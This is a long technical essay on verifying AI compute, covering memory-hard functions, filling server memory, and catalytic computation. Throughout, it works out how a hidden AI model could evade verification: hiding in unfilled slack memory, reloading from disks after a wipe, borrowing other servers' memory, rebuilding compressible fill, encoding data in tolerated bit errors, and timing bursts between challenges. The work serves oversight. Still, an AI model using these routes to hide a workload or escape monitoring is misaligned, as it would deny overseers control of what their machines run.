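Each measure of a function is the lowest value achieved by any algorithm that computes it. Percival's definition uses space-time complexity. In 2015, Alwen and Serbinenko pointed out that a calculation may need its peak memory only briefly, so someone running many copies can stagger the peaks and need far less memory than the peak multiplied by the number of copies. They proposed cumulative memory complexity because it adds up correctly over many copies.

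The sum doesn't show how memory use was spread over time. A calculation that uses 100 GB for 100 seconds and one that uses 1 GB for 10,000 seconds both total 10,000 gigabyte-seconds. On a 192 GB processor, the slower one leaves 191 GB free for almost three hours. A deadline of 100 seconds would force the average up to 100 GB, but the prover could use all 192 GB for 52 seconds and leave the memory free for the other 48. Of the three measures, only sustained space complexity counts how long memory use stayed above a given level.

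scrypt illustrates the difference. Its cumulative complexity is proportional to *N*², the most that any function computable in *N* sequential steps can have, yet a patient prover can compute it with two entries in memory.

Alwen and colleagues introduced the sustained measure and built a function that an honest machine computes in *n* steps. Every other method, however many hashes it computes in parallel, is guaranteed to need memory proportional to *n*/log *n* for a number of steps proportional to *n*. With a billion steps, the logarithm is about 30, so the guarantee covers perhaps a thirtieth of the memory an honest machine might use, before any constant factors.

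Blocki and Holman explain that a guarantee without the logarithm is impossible, because any function that takes *N* sequential steps can also be computed with memory proportional to *N*/log *N*, given exponential time. For a new function called DEGSample, they instead prove that a prover either holds memory proportional to *N* for a number of steps proportional to *N*, or has a cumulative memory use, summed over all steps, of roughly *N*^2.5, compared with *N*² for an honest run. For a million labels, *N*^2.5 is about 1,000 times the honest total, ignoring constants. A prover that took this second option without ever exceeding the honest amount of memory would need about 1,000 times as long, which even a loose deadline would rule out.

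This is the right kind of guarantee for a licensing authority, but the authority also needs the constant of proportionality, which the theorem doesn't give. "Proportional to *N*" could mean 90 per cent of the table or 1 per cent.

Blocki and Holman proved their result directly for provers that may store arbitrary data, whereas earlier work on such functions relied on the pebbling game. The distinction matters because an algorithm can be more efficient than any limited to pebbling, as De Rezende, Engström and Reyzin show in *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model* (2026).

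### Argon2 and bandwidth-hard functions

Argon2 won an international competition for password hashing. Its Argon2i variant reads its table at positions fixed in advance, so that someone who can observe the memory accesses learns nothing about the password. In Argon2d, as in scrypt, the positions depend on the data. Argon2id begins with fixed positions and then switches to data-dependent ones. Fixed positions let an attacker plan ahead and discard entries that won't be needed soon. According to Blocki and Holman, they limit the cumulative complexity of any such function to about *N*² log log *N*/log *N*. In a licensing check the input is a random number that doesn't need to be kept secret, so the authority would do better with positions that depend on the data. For Argon2id, Blocki and Holman proved the first meaningful trade-offs between sustained and cumulative memory.

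Ren and Devadas proposed bandwidth-hard functions in 2017. On an ordinary processor, most of the energy these functions use goes into moving data to and from memory, and a custom chip can save little of that energy. The guarantee concerns memory traffic, but a table somewhat larger than the processor's cache can generate plenty of traffic and still leave most of the main memory free.

### What a timely answer shows

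If the output is correct and arrives before a well-chosen deadline, the verifier learns that the machine used memory and time on this evaluation. It doesn't learn that the rest of the memory was empty. A correct answer to a 1 GiB challenge on a 192 GB processor leaves about 191 GB unaccounted for. With a 96 GB table, half the processor's memory could still hold a hidden workload. A challenge excludes small programs only if its table is nearly as large as the memory, and the verifier still needs a reliable figure for the memory's true capacity.

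Many small challenges can replace one large one, but only if they run at the same time. Suppose the verifier sends 178 challenges of 1 GiB each to a processor with 192 GB of memory. If the deadline allows twice the honest running time, the prover can solve 89 of them and then reuse the same memory for the other 89, leaving half the processor's memory free throughout.

The output also doesn't show that the table stayed in memory afterwards. The prover needs the table only until the last read and can then delete it.

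### Designs that are cheap to check

To check a scrypt answer, the verifier has to repeat the whole calculation, which takes as much memory as the prover used. *Provably Memory-Hard Proofs of Work With Memory-Easy Verification* (Blocki and Smearsoll, 2025) describes a proof that takes little memory to check. As in a proof of space, the prover commits to the labels of a graph and reveals a few of them. Unlike in a proof of space, the commitment determines which labels are revealed, and the prover can discard the labels once the proof is finished. The size of the proof and the time to check it grow only as a power of log *N*.

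Memory-hard challenges prove that whoever produced a valid answer used cumulative memory (memory use summed over time) of at least about *N*²/log *N*. An earlier design of the same type, by Biryukov and Khovratovich, used Argon2d and had no formal security proof, and Dinur and Nadler found an attack on it in 2017. A poster on the new scheme, *Memory-Hard Proofs of Work* (2025), is subtitled "How can I charge a meaningful computation fee?" Cumulative memory is a good basis for such a fee because a spammer can't avoid it by using less memory for longer. But a licensing authority couldn't rule out that most of the memory was free for other work during the challenge.

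*PoSME* (Proof of Sequential Memory Execution; Condrey, 2026) proposes a function whose speed is limited by memory latency, the delay before requested data arrives. The prover fills a 1 GiB area of memory, called the arena, and then takes about 67 million steps through it. Each step reads eight blocks one after another, with each address depending on the contents of the block before, and then overwrites one block with a value that depends on everything it has just read. Because the arena keeps changing, unlike scrypt's table, which stays fixed once it is full, a prover who has discarded a block must replay its history to get it back.

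Condrey tested the function on 17 CPU platforms. A step took about 1.8 to 4.1 microseconds, and hashing accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of that. He attributes the rest to waiting for memory. But he estimates that the nine memory accesses in a step should take about 0.45 microseconds, so something else must account for much of the time.

He also ran the function on GPUs of four architectures, which were 14 to 19 times slower than the CPUs in the same machines. The comparison used a 64 MiB arena and a single thread on each GPU. These CPUs took 5.4 to 7.1 microseconds per step, longer than any of the 17 platforms had taken with the larger arena, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than this ratio. At the speed measured on an H100, a common AI processor, a full run of 67 million steps would take about an hour and a half.

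This slowness helps stop attackers from gaining an advantage with better hardware, but a verifier would have to run many arenas side by side to fill an AI processor. Condrey calculates that an H100 with 80 GiB of memory has room for at most 80 arenas, which together would use less than 9 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

In a revised specification, *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)* (May 2026), Condrey withdrew an earlier table of storage penalties as misleading and published a new one. In the new table, at the recommended settings, a prover who keeps half the arena does five times as much computation as an honest prover, and one who keeps a tenth does 65 times as much. The specification contradicts itself on small omissions, which matter to a verifier trying to exclude a 1 GB model. With 10 per cent of the arena missing, the formula behind the table gives 9 per cent more computation,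 while the theorem that the formula is meant to prove gives 89 per cent more. With 1 per cent missing, the formula gives 0.08 per cent more and the theorem 8 per cent.

The penalty also applies only to the arena, and an honest prover needs about twice that much memory in total, partly for the hash tree that records each change. If 192 GB were filled in this way, the bound would cover about 96 GB. Checking a 2 GiB arena takes an estimated 2.2 million hashes, or six milliseconds on a desktop computer, but the verifier also has to compute the hash tree of the initial arena, which takes more than 67 million further hashes.

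Condrey states that PoSME proves a number of steps, not a length of time. He estimates in his specification that HBM can answer random reads up to twice as fast as ordinary memory, and memory built into the processor chip 5 to 28 times as fast. A prover with HBM might thus meet a deadline set for ordinary memory in half the time and use the rest for other work. The prover also records small variations in its own timing, which are supposed to expose unusual hardware, but Condrey concedes elsewhere in the specification that a prover can forge the timings it reports.

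### What matters for occupying a machine

Designers of password functions worry about an attacker who runs the same function billions of times on the cheapest hardware, and designers of mining functions want a laptop owner to be able to compete with a factory of custom chips. Both therefore care about average cost. A licensing authority, by contrast, tests one machine to find out whether any of its memory was free. It can tolerate a function that runs cheaply on special hardware, as long as it knows the prover's speed well enough to set the deadline. It needs a function that heavily penalises a prover for leaving out even one per cent of the table, and a numerical guarantee of how much memory stayed in use and for how long. Quick verification, which mining also requires, becomes useful when the authority has thousands of processors to test.

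A challenge that fills the processor also pushes out the declared program, so the authority could run it only during pauses in the declared work. After the challenge, a hidden model could resume running as soon as a copy had loaded. A 1 GB model would load in a fifth of a second from a local disk that reads 5 GB a second.

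## How well does memory filling work on AI servers?

An AI server's memory is harder to fill than a sensor's because it comes in several kinds, and an operating system controls access to most of them. The engineering firm Amodo Design tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and then on a server with Nvidia H200 processors. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates from these trials that filling one compute tray (a server unit in a rack) of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if the tray's disks have to be filled too. These figures correct the ones in the original post, which were wrong because it left out part of the security requirement.

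### Where a server keeps its data

A hidden program could survive in any part of the server that stores data, so the verifier needs a list of all of them.

| Memory | How the prover can fill it | What stays unfilled |
|---|---|---|
| HBM on the AI processors | The AI processor computes the fill | Space for drivers and keys |
| Main memory | The CPU computes the fill | The operating system and the filling program's working space |
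| Registers and caches | No separate test so far | Whatever the filling program is using |
| Solid-state disks | The CPU computes the fill and writes it to disk | Spare flash that the computer can't address |
| Network switches | No method yet | Everything |

Even main memory is awkward to fill, because a program normally can't choose where its data goes. The operating system gives the program virtual addresses, and a circuit called the memory management unit translates them into physical ones. When memory runs short, the operating system moves some of the data to disk. If a program writes 100 GB of fill, part of it may therefore end up on disk while something else occupies the memory.

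Linux can give programs direct access to physical memory, but most versions disable this because malware could use it to alter the kernel, the core of the operating system. Amodo found that even with direct access, Linux sometimes paused the filling program, moved its data to disk or shut it down. The remedy was to run the program inside the kernel, where it can switch off the transfer to disk. But if the program takes memory that the operating system needs, the machine crashes.

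An honest prover needs the operating system to fill the memory, but the operating system itself takes up space, and the prover can't show the verifier that this space is full.

### The Raspberry Pi trial

The Raspberry Pi 5 had 2 GB of memory and a solid-state disk. Amodo removed almost everything from its version of Linux, including the display drivers, and had the Pi load it over the network instead of from a memory card. The filling program used the graph labelling of Bursuc and colleagues, in which each block of fill is the hash of earlier blocks. To save working memory, it wrote each node's list of predecessors into the space reserved for the node's label, then overwrote the list with the label.

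The first working version filled more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and the entire disk, but slowly. Amodo then sped it up by spreading the graph over several processor cores and using instructions that apply the same operation to several numbers at once. The hardest part was working out which memory the program could safely overwrite, because a mistake could crash the machine.

Roughly 100 MB, about 5 per cent of the memory, stayed unfilled. The share should be smaller on a large server, because an operating system doesn't grow in proportion to the memory.

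### Generating the fill on an H200 server

Graph labelling hashes very short inputs, but designers usually optimise hash functions for long ones. Amodo therefore timed several functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes. On the GPU, only BLAKE3 was practical, because it runs well in parallel. On the server's 32-core AMD processor, SipHash and Dual-AES-PRF were faster than BLAKE3 and SHA. Amodo chose BLAKE3 for the HBM and Dual-AES-PRF for main memory and disks. Using two functions also makes it harder for a cheating prover to recompute main memory's missing labels on the GPU, or the HBM's missing labels on the CPU.

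samdorey argues that the hash function doesn't need to be cryptographically strong as long as it behaves like a random oracle. That is a demanding condition, and it isn't clear that Dual-AES-PRF meets it. The function uses a key, and the standard guarantee for such functions holds only against someone who doesn't know the key. Here the prover must know it to compute the labels, so the function would need a separate analysis.

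The first estimate was for 130 GiB of memory (about 140 GB) filled from a single graph. With 32 bytes per label, the memory holds about 4.4 billion labels. At nearly 2,100 hashes for each of them, mostly for intermediate labels that the prover later overwrites, filling the memory takes about 9.1 trillion hashes. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, the time is

*t* = (9.1 × 10^12) / (40.9 × 10^6) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

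or almost 62 hours (samdorey gives 61).

Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own graph, makes this much faster. The deadline determines how small the chunks can be. A cheating prover can compute 40,900 hashes in 1 millisecond, so if the verifier allows that long for an answer, recomputing a missing label must take more than 40,900 hashes in sequence. This construction requires a power of two, so the minimum is 65,536. Each chunk then holds 65,536 labels, or 2 MiB, and the 130 GiB contain 66,560 chunks. For the GPU, Amodo used a minimum of 32,768 hashes.

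Smaller graphs need fewer intermediate labels, and the number of hashes per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. Going from 2^32 labels to 2^16 halves the logarithm and cuts the work to about a quarter, or 520 hashes per stored label, which would take about 15 hours at the same speed. Most of the remaining saving comes from working on many chunks at once. samdorey doesn't specify whether 40.9 million hashes a second is the speed of a single thread, but if it is, the 32 threads in the test would finish in just under half an hour. Scaling the measurements for both kinds of processor to the memory of a GB200 tray gives 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes.

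The safety margin is thin. At the measured speed, recomputing a missing label takes at least 1.6 milliseconds, so a prover with a hidden circuit that hashes 1.6 times as fast could meet the 1-millisecond deadline. Using chunks of 2^20 labels would widen the margin by raising the recomputation time to about 26 milliseconds. Total hashing would rise by only about 56 per cent, and the tray would then need a little over an hour.

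The gap in Bursuc and colleagues' proof also remains. If the prover may guess, their formula gives no guarantee for at least 12 per cent of the memory (about 16 GiB out of 130), even if each chunk is counted separately.

Splitting the memory into chunks also reduces the verifier's work, since it has to compute only the chunks it asks about. To find a 1 GB gap in the 130 GiB with 99 per cent probability, it needs about 640 challenges, which means labelling at most 640 of the 66,560 chunks. This is about 1 per cent of the prover's work, and the verifier can do it in advance. Amodo has not yet published its own estimate for the challenge phase, but 640 challenges at 1 millisecond each would take less than a second.

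Amodo had the server generate the fill because it expected the network to be the bottleneck if the verifier sent it. A full rack, including its disks, needs about 500 TB of fill, which would take nearly three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. But in the 43 minutes that a tray needs to hash its fill, the same link could deliver 128 TB, more than six times the HBM of the 100-processor rack in the earlier examples. Sending the fill therefore looks faster for memory other than disks, if the verifier can bring such a link to the machine. The verifier can generate the fill from a secret key, so it doesn't have to store it.

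### Disks

Amodo tested a 1 TB disk with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second. At that speed, the disk would fill in about four minutes, but it took about an hour and 35 minutes. Most disks of this size have a fast area of around 30 GB, and the rest can't sustain the advertised speed. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped and fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB a second, and it averaged 160 MiB a second over the whole disk. At that average, the 15 TB on a GB200 tray would take almost 25 hours to fill.

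If the 15 TB were spread across fifteen such disks writing at the same time, filling them would take about 95 minutes. samdorey plans to look into parallel writing and expects newer disks to be faster, but thinks the amount of disk space will remain the main constraint. Hashing could also become a bottleneck. If each of the 32 threads on the test server computes 40.9 million hashes a second, generating 15 TB of fill would take about 50 hours. A GB200 tray has more processor cores, and Amodo is also considering using the GPUs to generate the fill for the disks.

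The wipe can't skip the disks, because a hidden model could reload from one of them within a second of the wipe. The 43-minute figure is therefore useful only if the tray has no disks, or if the verifier can be sure that nothing undeclared comes back from them. One way would be to keep all storage outside the trays, behind links that the verifier monitors. samdorey lists this as a question for future work, along with whether wiping part of a system at a time would be enough.

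### How much stays unfilled

samdorey thinks a minimal version of Linux should bring the unfillable memory below 1 GiB in total. This is a target, and Amodo still has to find out how small the system can be once it includes the GPU drivers. Solid-state disks also have spare flash to replace worn-out cells, and the computer can't write to it directly. Cankaya lists the possible misuse of this spare capacity as an open question.

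A 1 GB language model would just fit into 1 GiB of unfilled memory. An honest machine needs some of this space for its operating system, but the verifier can't tell whether a dishonest operator has installed a smaller system and put a model in the rest. If every tray in the 100-processor rack had four processors and left 1 GiB unfilled, the rack would have about 27 GB of slack. A single 1 GB model takes up only 0.005 per cent of the rack's HBM. A mouse emulation needs 1 to 2 TB, so it would have to be spread over the leftover space of at least a thousand trays.

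A hidden AI that uses the same model as the declared program would only need to preserve its record of past events through the memory wipe. At six bytes per English word, 1 GiB holds about 180 million words.

### Why everything must be full at once

If the prover fills the disks one at a time, it can move hidden data to whichever disk is free. It can also move hidden data between trays if the verifier can't see the traffic between them. Everything that hidden data could reach must therefore be full at once. On a single tray, the prover fills the memory and the disks first, and then the verifier asks for blocks from both in random order. The memory has to stay full until the slowest disk is ready, so the processors can't do their normal work during the 24 hours either.

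Cankaya suggests grouping a few hundred AI processors into a sealed unit and monitoring every link to the outside. The whole unit would have to stop for each wipe. Its trays can generate their fill in parallel, so wiping the unit needn't take longer than wiping one tray, but the owner would need other machines to do its work in the meantime.

Requiring fast answers might make it unnecessary to wipe several machines at once. A server reads its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds. Data centres also use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a server read another's memory over the network without involving the other's processor, but this takes 1 to 2 microseconds, at least ten times as long. Cankaya estimates that a network card's timing varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds if the software bypasses the usual operating-system routines. With variation that small, a device at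 the server's network connection could recognise the delay from reading another server's memory. Reading from a disk would be slower still, since even a very fast solid-state disk takes about 3 microseconds for a small read.

The 1 millisecond deadline in Amodo's calculation prevents the prover from recomputing labels, but it is far too long to prevent borrowing memory in the same building. In that time, a cheating tray could fetch data from another server hundreds of times, and light in a fibre could reach a machine 100 kilometres away and return. A deadline of 1 microsecond would leave time for only about 41 hashes, so the chunks could be much smaller and the hashing might fall to about a seventh, but the honest server would also have to answer within that microsecond.

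As far as Cankaya knew when he wrote, nobody had used network timing to tell one server's memory from another's, or systematically measured response times from different points in the network. Earlier methods mostly placed the timing device very close to the memory. LightSec, a follow-up to memory-printing on mobile phones, used the phone's SIM card because its connection is slow but varies little in timing. One timing device per server would be expensive. Cankaya thinks one per group of tightly linked AI processors would cost far less than the hardware it monitors, though the verifier would then have to treat the group as a single machine and fill all its memory at once.

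Cankaya's working paper of 23 June 2026 also mentions a forthcoming paper on "computational accounting", a method based on filling memory. An outside auditor sends data over the network until main memory, HBM and caches are full, then asks for randomly chosen parts of it back by a deadline. A search in early October 2026 found no published paper under that name.

### What repeated wipes cost

A wipe covers only one moment, so the verifier has to repeat it. The machine does no declared work during each wipe, and the table gives the share of working time lost.

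| Time from the start of one wipe to the next | Without disks (43 minutes) | With disks (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | impossible |
| 1 day | 3% | 100% |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 14% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 3% |

These figures leave out the challenges, the restart and the reloading. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If the same percentages apply to lost time, the 1 per cent target allows a wipe about every three days without disks, or every hundred days with them.

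How often the verifier needs to wipe the memory depends on how quickly a hidden program could be reloaded. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 1 GB model takes 2.8 hours to load. To keep it from finishing, the verifier would have to start a wipe about every three and a half hours, and wiping would take up a fifth of the machine's time. This schedule works only if nothing usable survives in the unfilled memory and the model can't run before it has loaded completely.

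If a hidden program could only get in through a covert channel, such as radio signals or changes in the power supply, wipes could be much rarer. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such channels to less than kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, 1 GB would take about three months to load. But the declared program has to receive its own data much faster, so the verifier would also have to make sure that no hidden program comes in with that data.

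## Can a full memory still be used to compute?

A hidden program can make some use of memory that is full of fill, although the methods described so far assume it can't. Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues (2014) showed in *Computing with a full memory* that a program can borrow memory that holds someone else's data, change the data during a calculation, and restore it at the end. The program can then solve problems that seem to need far more free memory than it has. They called this method catalytic computation, because a chemical catalyst also helps a reaction and is unchanged afterwards.

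They imagine a hard drive full of pictures and films that the owner wants to keep but doesn't need at the moment. The program can't choose what is on the drive, so its method must work for any contents, including data that can't be compressed. The full drive can still help the program compute, even though its contents have to survive in some form at every step. "That was a shocker for everyone," Bruno Loff, then a graduate student on the project, told Quanta Magazine (2025).

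### Multiplying with borrowed registers

Suppose a program has to multiply *x* by *y* and can borrow two registers (memory cells that hold one number each), which contain unknown numbers *a* and *b*. It also has an empty cell for the output. It adds *x* and *y* to the registers and later subtracts them again. In between, it adds the product of the two registers to the output or subtracts it, four times in all:

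*ab* − (*a* + *x*)*b* + (*a* + *x*)(*b* + *y*) − *a*(*b* + *y*) = *xy*.

The table follows the calculation for *a* = 7, *b* = 4, *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.

| Step | First register | Second register | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Add the registers' product to the output | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Add *x* to the first register | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| Subtract the product from the output | 10 | 4 | −12 |
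| Add *y* to the second register | 10 | 6 | −12 |
| Add the product to the output | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| Subtract *x* from the first register | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Subtract the product from the output | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract *y* from the second register | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The output is 3 × 2 = 6, and the registers hold 7 and 4 again. The method works for any *a* and *b*, because every term that contains them cancels out.

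The trick is useful when *x* and *y* are themselves the results of long calculations, since the program could simply multiply values that were already in memory. The part of the program that computes *x* can add it directly to a borrowed register and later run in reverse to remove it, so intermediate results never need an empty cell. Koucký's *Catalytic computation* traces the technique to Ben-Or and Cleve, who showed that three registers are enough for any formula made of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The technique is slow because each multiplication runs the programs for *x* and *y* twice each. A formula nested *d* levels deep can take 4^*d* steps, about a million for ten levels and a trillion for twenty.

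### What full memory adds

Theorists mostly study a version called catalytic logarithmic space, or CL. For an input of *n* bits, the machine has empty memory proportional to log *n* and a full memory polynomial in *n*, such as *n*². The input is read-only and doesn't count as memory. For a billion bits of input, log *n* is about 30, so the empty memory can hold little more than a few counters.

Buhrman and colleagues proved that CL contains uniform TC¹, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of majority gates and NOT gates can solve with a depth proportional to log *n*. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and "uniform" means that a program with logarithmic memory can generate the circuits. The class includes computing the determinant of a matrix and deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. No known method does either in logarithmic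 space without the full memory, but nobody has proved that it's impossible, so the advantage of full memory is still a conjecture.

They also proved that every problem in CL belongs to ZPP, the class of problems that randomised programs can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Two runs on the same input that start with different data in the full memory can never reach the same state of the whole machine, because from then on they would proceed identically and one of them would restore the wrong data. With *c* bits of full memory and *s* bits of empty memory, including the program's counters and pointers, the 2^*c* possible starting contents share 2^(*c*+*s*) machine states, so a run takes at most 2^*s* steps on average. With 10 empty bits, that is about a thousand steps, however large the full memory.

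*Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (Koucký, Mertz and colleagues, 2025) proves that a machine in CL gains nothing from being allowed to guess. It also describes how catalytic techniques led to a result about ordinary memory. That work began with the tree evaluation problem, which is to find the value at the top of a tree. Each leaf holds a value, and every other node holds a rule for computing its value from those of its children. The obvious method stores one child's value while it computes the next, so taller trees require storing more values at once. Stephen Cook and Yuval Filmus had hoped to prove that tree evaluation needs a lot of memory, but their plan relied on the assumption that full memory doesn't help. James Cook and Ian Mertz then used catalytic techniques to solve the problem in surprisingly little space.

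In 2025 Ryan Williams used their algorithm to prove that any calculation taking *t* steps can run in memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million memory cells, ignoring constant factors. A program may therefore normally use far more memory than the minimum it needs, though running it in that minimum could take unreasonably long.

### Scratch space and storage

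A hidden AI system needs scratch space for intermediate results and lasting storage for data such as its weights and its record of past events. Catalytic computing can use the filled memory only as scratch space, because it must restore the original contents afterward.

Suppose the machine has *C* bits of memory in all, and must be able to return *U* bits of random fill without outside help. Let *H* be the number of bits in the mind's state. At every moment the contents of the memory must determine both the fill, which has to come back, and the state from which the mind will continue. There are 2^(*U*+*H*) combinations of fill and state, each of which needs its own memory contents, and only 2^*C* contents are possible. Therefore

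*H* ≤ *C* − *U*.

A hidden workload's state must fit in the memory left over from the random fill, and this limit holds in the middle of a catalytic calculation as well as during a challenge. If 191.5 GB of a processor's 192 GB of memory must hold random fill, the workload has 0.5 GB for its state, however it uses the rest.

The fill can still help because intermediate results contain no new information. In the multiplication example, the first register briefly holds 10. A machine that had lost *x* couldn't determine whether this was 7 + 3 or 8 + 2, so it could neither restore *a* nor recover *x*. The machine must therefore keep *x* elsewhere or be able to recompute it. It can recompute intermediate results from the input, but it can recompute a mind's memory of yesterday only if it has a record of what happened.

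Kaplan, Kaplan and Kaplan (2026), in *Streaming with Catalytic Memory*, studied programs that read a long stream of data with too little memory to store it. Full memory helps a great deal if the program can read the stream several times, but not at all if it can read the stream only once. With full memory and four passes, for example, a program can count the distinct items exactly. They compare the single-pass case to a one-time pad, a code that hides a secret completely by adding a random number to it. A mind also sees the events it learns from only once, and it can replay only those it has stored.

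The catalytic model doesn't count the memory that holds the input, but a hidden mind's weights are part of its input and must be stored somewhere. The 1 GB language model still needs 1 GB of slack for its weights, or a link fast enough to read them from outside as it runs. To be safe, the verifier should therefore compare the slack with what the smallest mind must store, not counting the mind's scratch space.

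Borrowing scratch space from the fill makes little difference for most hidden workloads, but it matters for one that uses the declared program's own model and so needs no second copy of the weights. A running language model keeps a cache of calculations about the text so far, which can be thousands of times larger than the text. The machine can recompute this cache from the text and the weights, so only the text needs its own storage. In principle, the cache could occupy the borrowed space.

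A mind cut off from all outside events is another exception. If its program contains no randomness, its starting state determines its present state, so a machine could in theory recompute the mind's whole history instead of storing the result. But Buhrman and colleagues proved that a catalytic machine can't imitate a program instruction by instruction if the program needs much more empty memory than the machine has. Such a program can run for more steps than the average of 2^*s* allows. The machine might still reach the same answers through a different computation, but that might not count as a brain emulation, which is supposed to reproduce the brain's internal workings. The theorem describes how memory needs grow with input size and gives no figure for a particular machine.

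### Fill generated from a short seed

The storage bound holds only if the fill is incompressible. As with proofs of space, a machine that generated its fill from a short seed can erase the fill and rebuild it later. Koucký points out that the catalytic rules allow this whenever the contents can be compressed enough.

A hidden mind could then use the memory as real storage between challenges. Before each challenge, it would have to shrink to fit the slack or move to another machine. If the fill took two and a half hours to rebuild and the verifier tested the machine at the same time every day, a hidden mind could use the memory for more than 21 hours a day. Unannounced tests with short deadlines would prevent this, but the protection would then depend on the prover's speed and on keeping the schedule secret. Neither matters when the verifier has sent random fill.

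### Forgiving a few wrong bits

A verifier might want to allow an occasional wrong bit, since a cosmic ray can flip one even in a machine with no hidden workload. *Fully Characterizing Lossy Catalytic Computation* (Folkertsma, Mertz and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program allowed to leave *e* wrong bits in a full memory of *c* bits gains the equivalent of about *e* log *c* bits of empty memory, up to a constant factor. For a 192 GB processor, log *c* is about 40, so allowing a thousand wrong bits would provide the equivalent of roughly 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, of empty memory.

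An error can store more than one bit because its position also carries information. In a block of eight bits with positions numbered 0 to 7, the machine can combine the positions of all the ones with the bitwise operation XOR. If the ones are at positions 1, 4 and 6, the result is 3. Flipping the bit at position 6 changes the result to 5. The machine can produce any number from 0 to 7 by flipping at most one bit, so a single error can store three bits.

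Larger blocks store more bits per error. In blocks of 2,048 bits, each error stores 11 bits, so a 192 GB memory can hold the 1 GB model this way. A verifier that required only 99.9 per cent of bits to be correct would miss the model, because at most one bit in 2,048 would be wrong. But if the verifier compared 256-bit blocks exactly, about one in eight would be wrong, and 35 random challenges would find an error with 99 per cent probability. If the verifier allows any errors, it should therefore allow only a small fixed number across the whole memory.

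*Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (Koucký, Mertz and Sami, 2026) examines looser rules. In one model, the machine may destroy the entire contents of the full memory with probability *δ*, and must answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability ½ + *ε*. If *δ* is greater than 2*ε*, a machine with logarithmic empty memory can solve everything that an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial memory. The threshold is 2*ε* because the machine can toss a coin whenever it doesn't wipe the memory. If it wipes the memory in a tenth of its runs and uses the space to work out the answer, it is right 55 per cent of the time overall, so *δ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.05. If *δ* is below 2*ε* and the machine must finish in polynomial time, it can generally do no more than CL.

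The other two models limit the average number of errors, either over the machine's random choices or over the possible starting contents. Under a standard assumption about replacing randomness with deterministic methods, nearly all the models are equivalent to CL. Only letting the machine destroy the contents outright makes a large difference, and a verifier that checked the fill after each run would soon notice. A prover that destroyed the fill in a tenth of its runs would have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 50 runs undetected.

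### Challenges during a calculation

In the standard catalytic model, the memory has to be restored only at the end of the calculation. But a verifier can ask for a block at any time, and the machine has to undo its changes to that block before the deadline. If the block contains *a* + *x* and *x* is stored in empty memory, this takes one subtraction. If *x* isn't stored there and is the result of a long calculation, the machine has to recompute it first. So if the machine can always undo a change in time, it could also have recomputed the value quickly, and keeping that value in the fill saves little work.

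Suppose a hidden program keeps 1 GB of a 192 GB fill altered half the time and can't restore it before the deadline. A single random challenge has a 0.26 per cent chance of catching it. At one challenge a second, the verifier would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it within half an hour.

The program could avoid this by working in bursts short enough to finish or undo before it has to answer. The 1 GB model needs about 2 billion operations per token, which take 20 microseconds at 10^14 operations a second. Even if catalytic methods multiplied the arithmetic by 16, a token would take 0.32 milliseconds, ignoring the time to read memory. That fits within a deadline of 1 millisecond but not 1 microsecond. Under the looser deadline, the small model's need to store 1 GB of weights still excludes it.

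### How far this is from practical workloads

The first catalytic algorithms were impractically slow. Koucký roughly estimates that the 2014 method of finding a path through a network of *n* points takes *n*^9 steps on a Turing machine, the simple theoretical computer that these proofs use. For 1,000 points, that is 10^27 steps, or about 30 billion years at a billion steps a second. He expects a version for a machine with ordinary random-access memory to be substantially faster.

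A newer method by Cook and Pyne is far better. In *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory*, Chmel, Dudeja and colleagues (2026) consider it simple enough to use in practice and say it is slower than breadth-first search, the standard method, only by a factor that grows like a power of log *n*. The method borrows a register for every point and passes the registers' values along the links. Suppose a network has two routes from start to finish, one through point A and one through point B, and the registers hold 5 at the start, 1 at A, 8 at B and 2 at the finish. Adding the start's value to A and B gives 6 and 13, and adding those to the finish gives 21. The program undoes these additions, adds 1 to the start's register and repeats the process, which gives 23 at the finish. The difference between the two results, 2, is the number of routes.

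Chmel and colleagues reduced the borrowed memory to less than one register per point. Their randomised version takes slightly more than *n*² steps for each link, where *n* is the number of points, so a network with 1,000 points and 10,000 links would need at least 10 billion steps. They also found polynomial-time methods for comparing strings, including one that finds the smallest number of edits that turn one string into another.

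Running a neural network this way would be much harder, because it has many layers and each layer needs the results of the one before. Vinciguerra (2026) proved in *An Operator Approach to Register Programs for Catalytic Computing* that a program with borrowed registers and an output cell used only to collect results must add the input to the registers, or subtract it, at least four times to compute a polynomial of degree greater than three. If every layer had to recompute the layer below four times, a network of 30 layers would compute its first layer about 3 × 10^17 times. Keeping each layer's results in empty memory avoids the repetition. For one token in a small language model, these results take only kilobytes, so there would be little reason to borrow memory for them.

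Rounding is another obstacle. The borrowed registers return to their old values only if subtraction exactly reverses addition, as it does for whole numbers that wrap round when they overflow. Most AI software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With four digits, 1.234 + 1,000 rounds to 1,001, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 1 instead of 1.234. A hidden program would have to use whole numbers for its arithmetic on borrowed registers, and approximate functions other than addition and multiplication by combining those two operations.

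## Can timed challenges show that processors are busy?

A verifier can test a processor for spare capacity by giving it a timed challenge that needs every arithmetic unit. The verifier knows how long the fastest known solution takes, so a late answer suggests that the processor was also doing other work.

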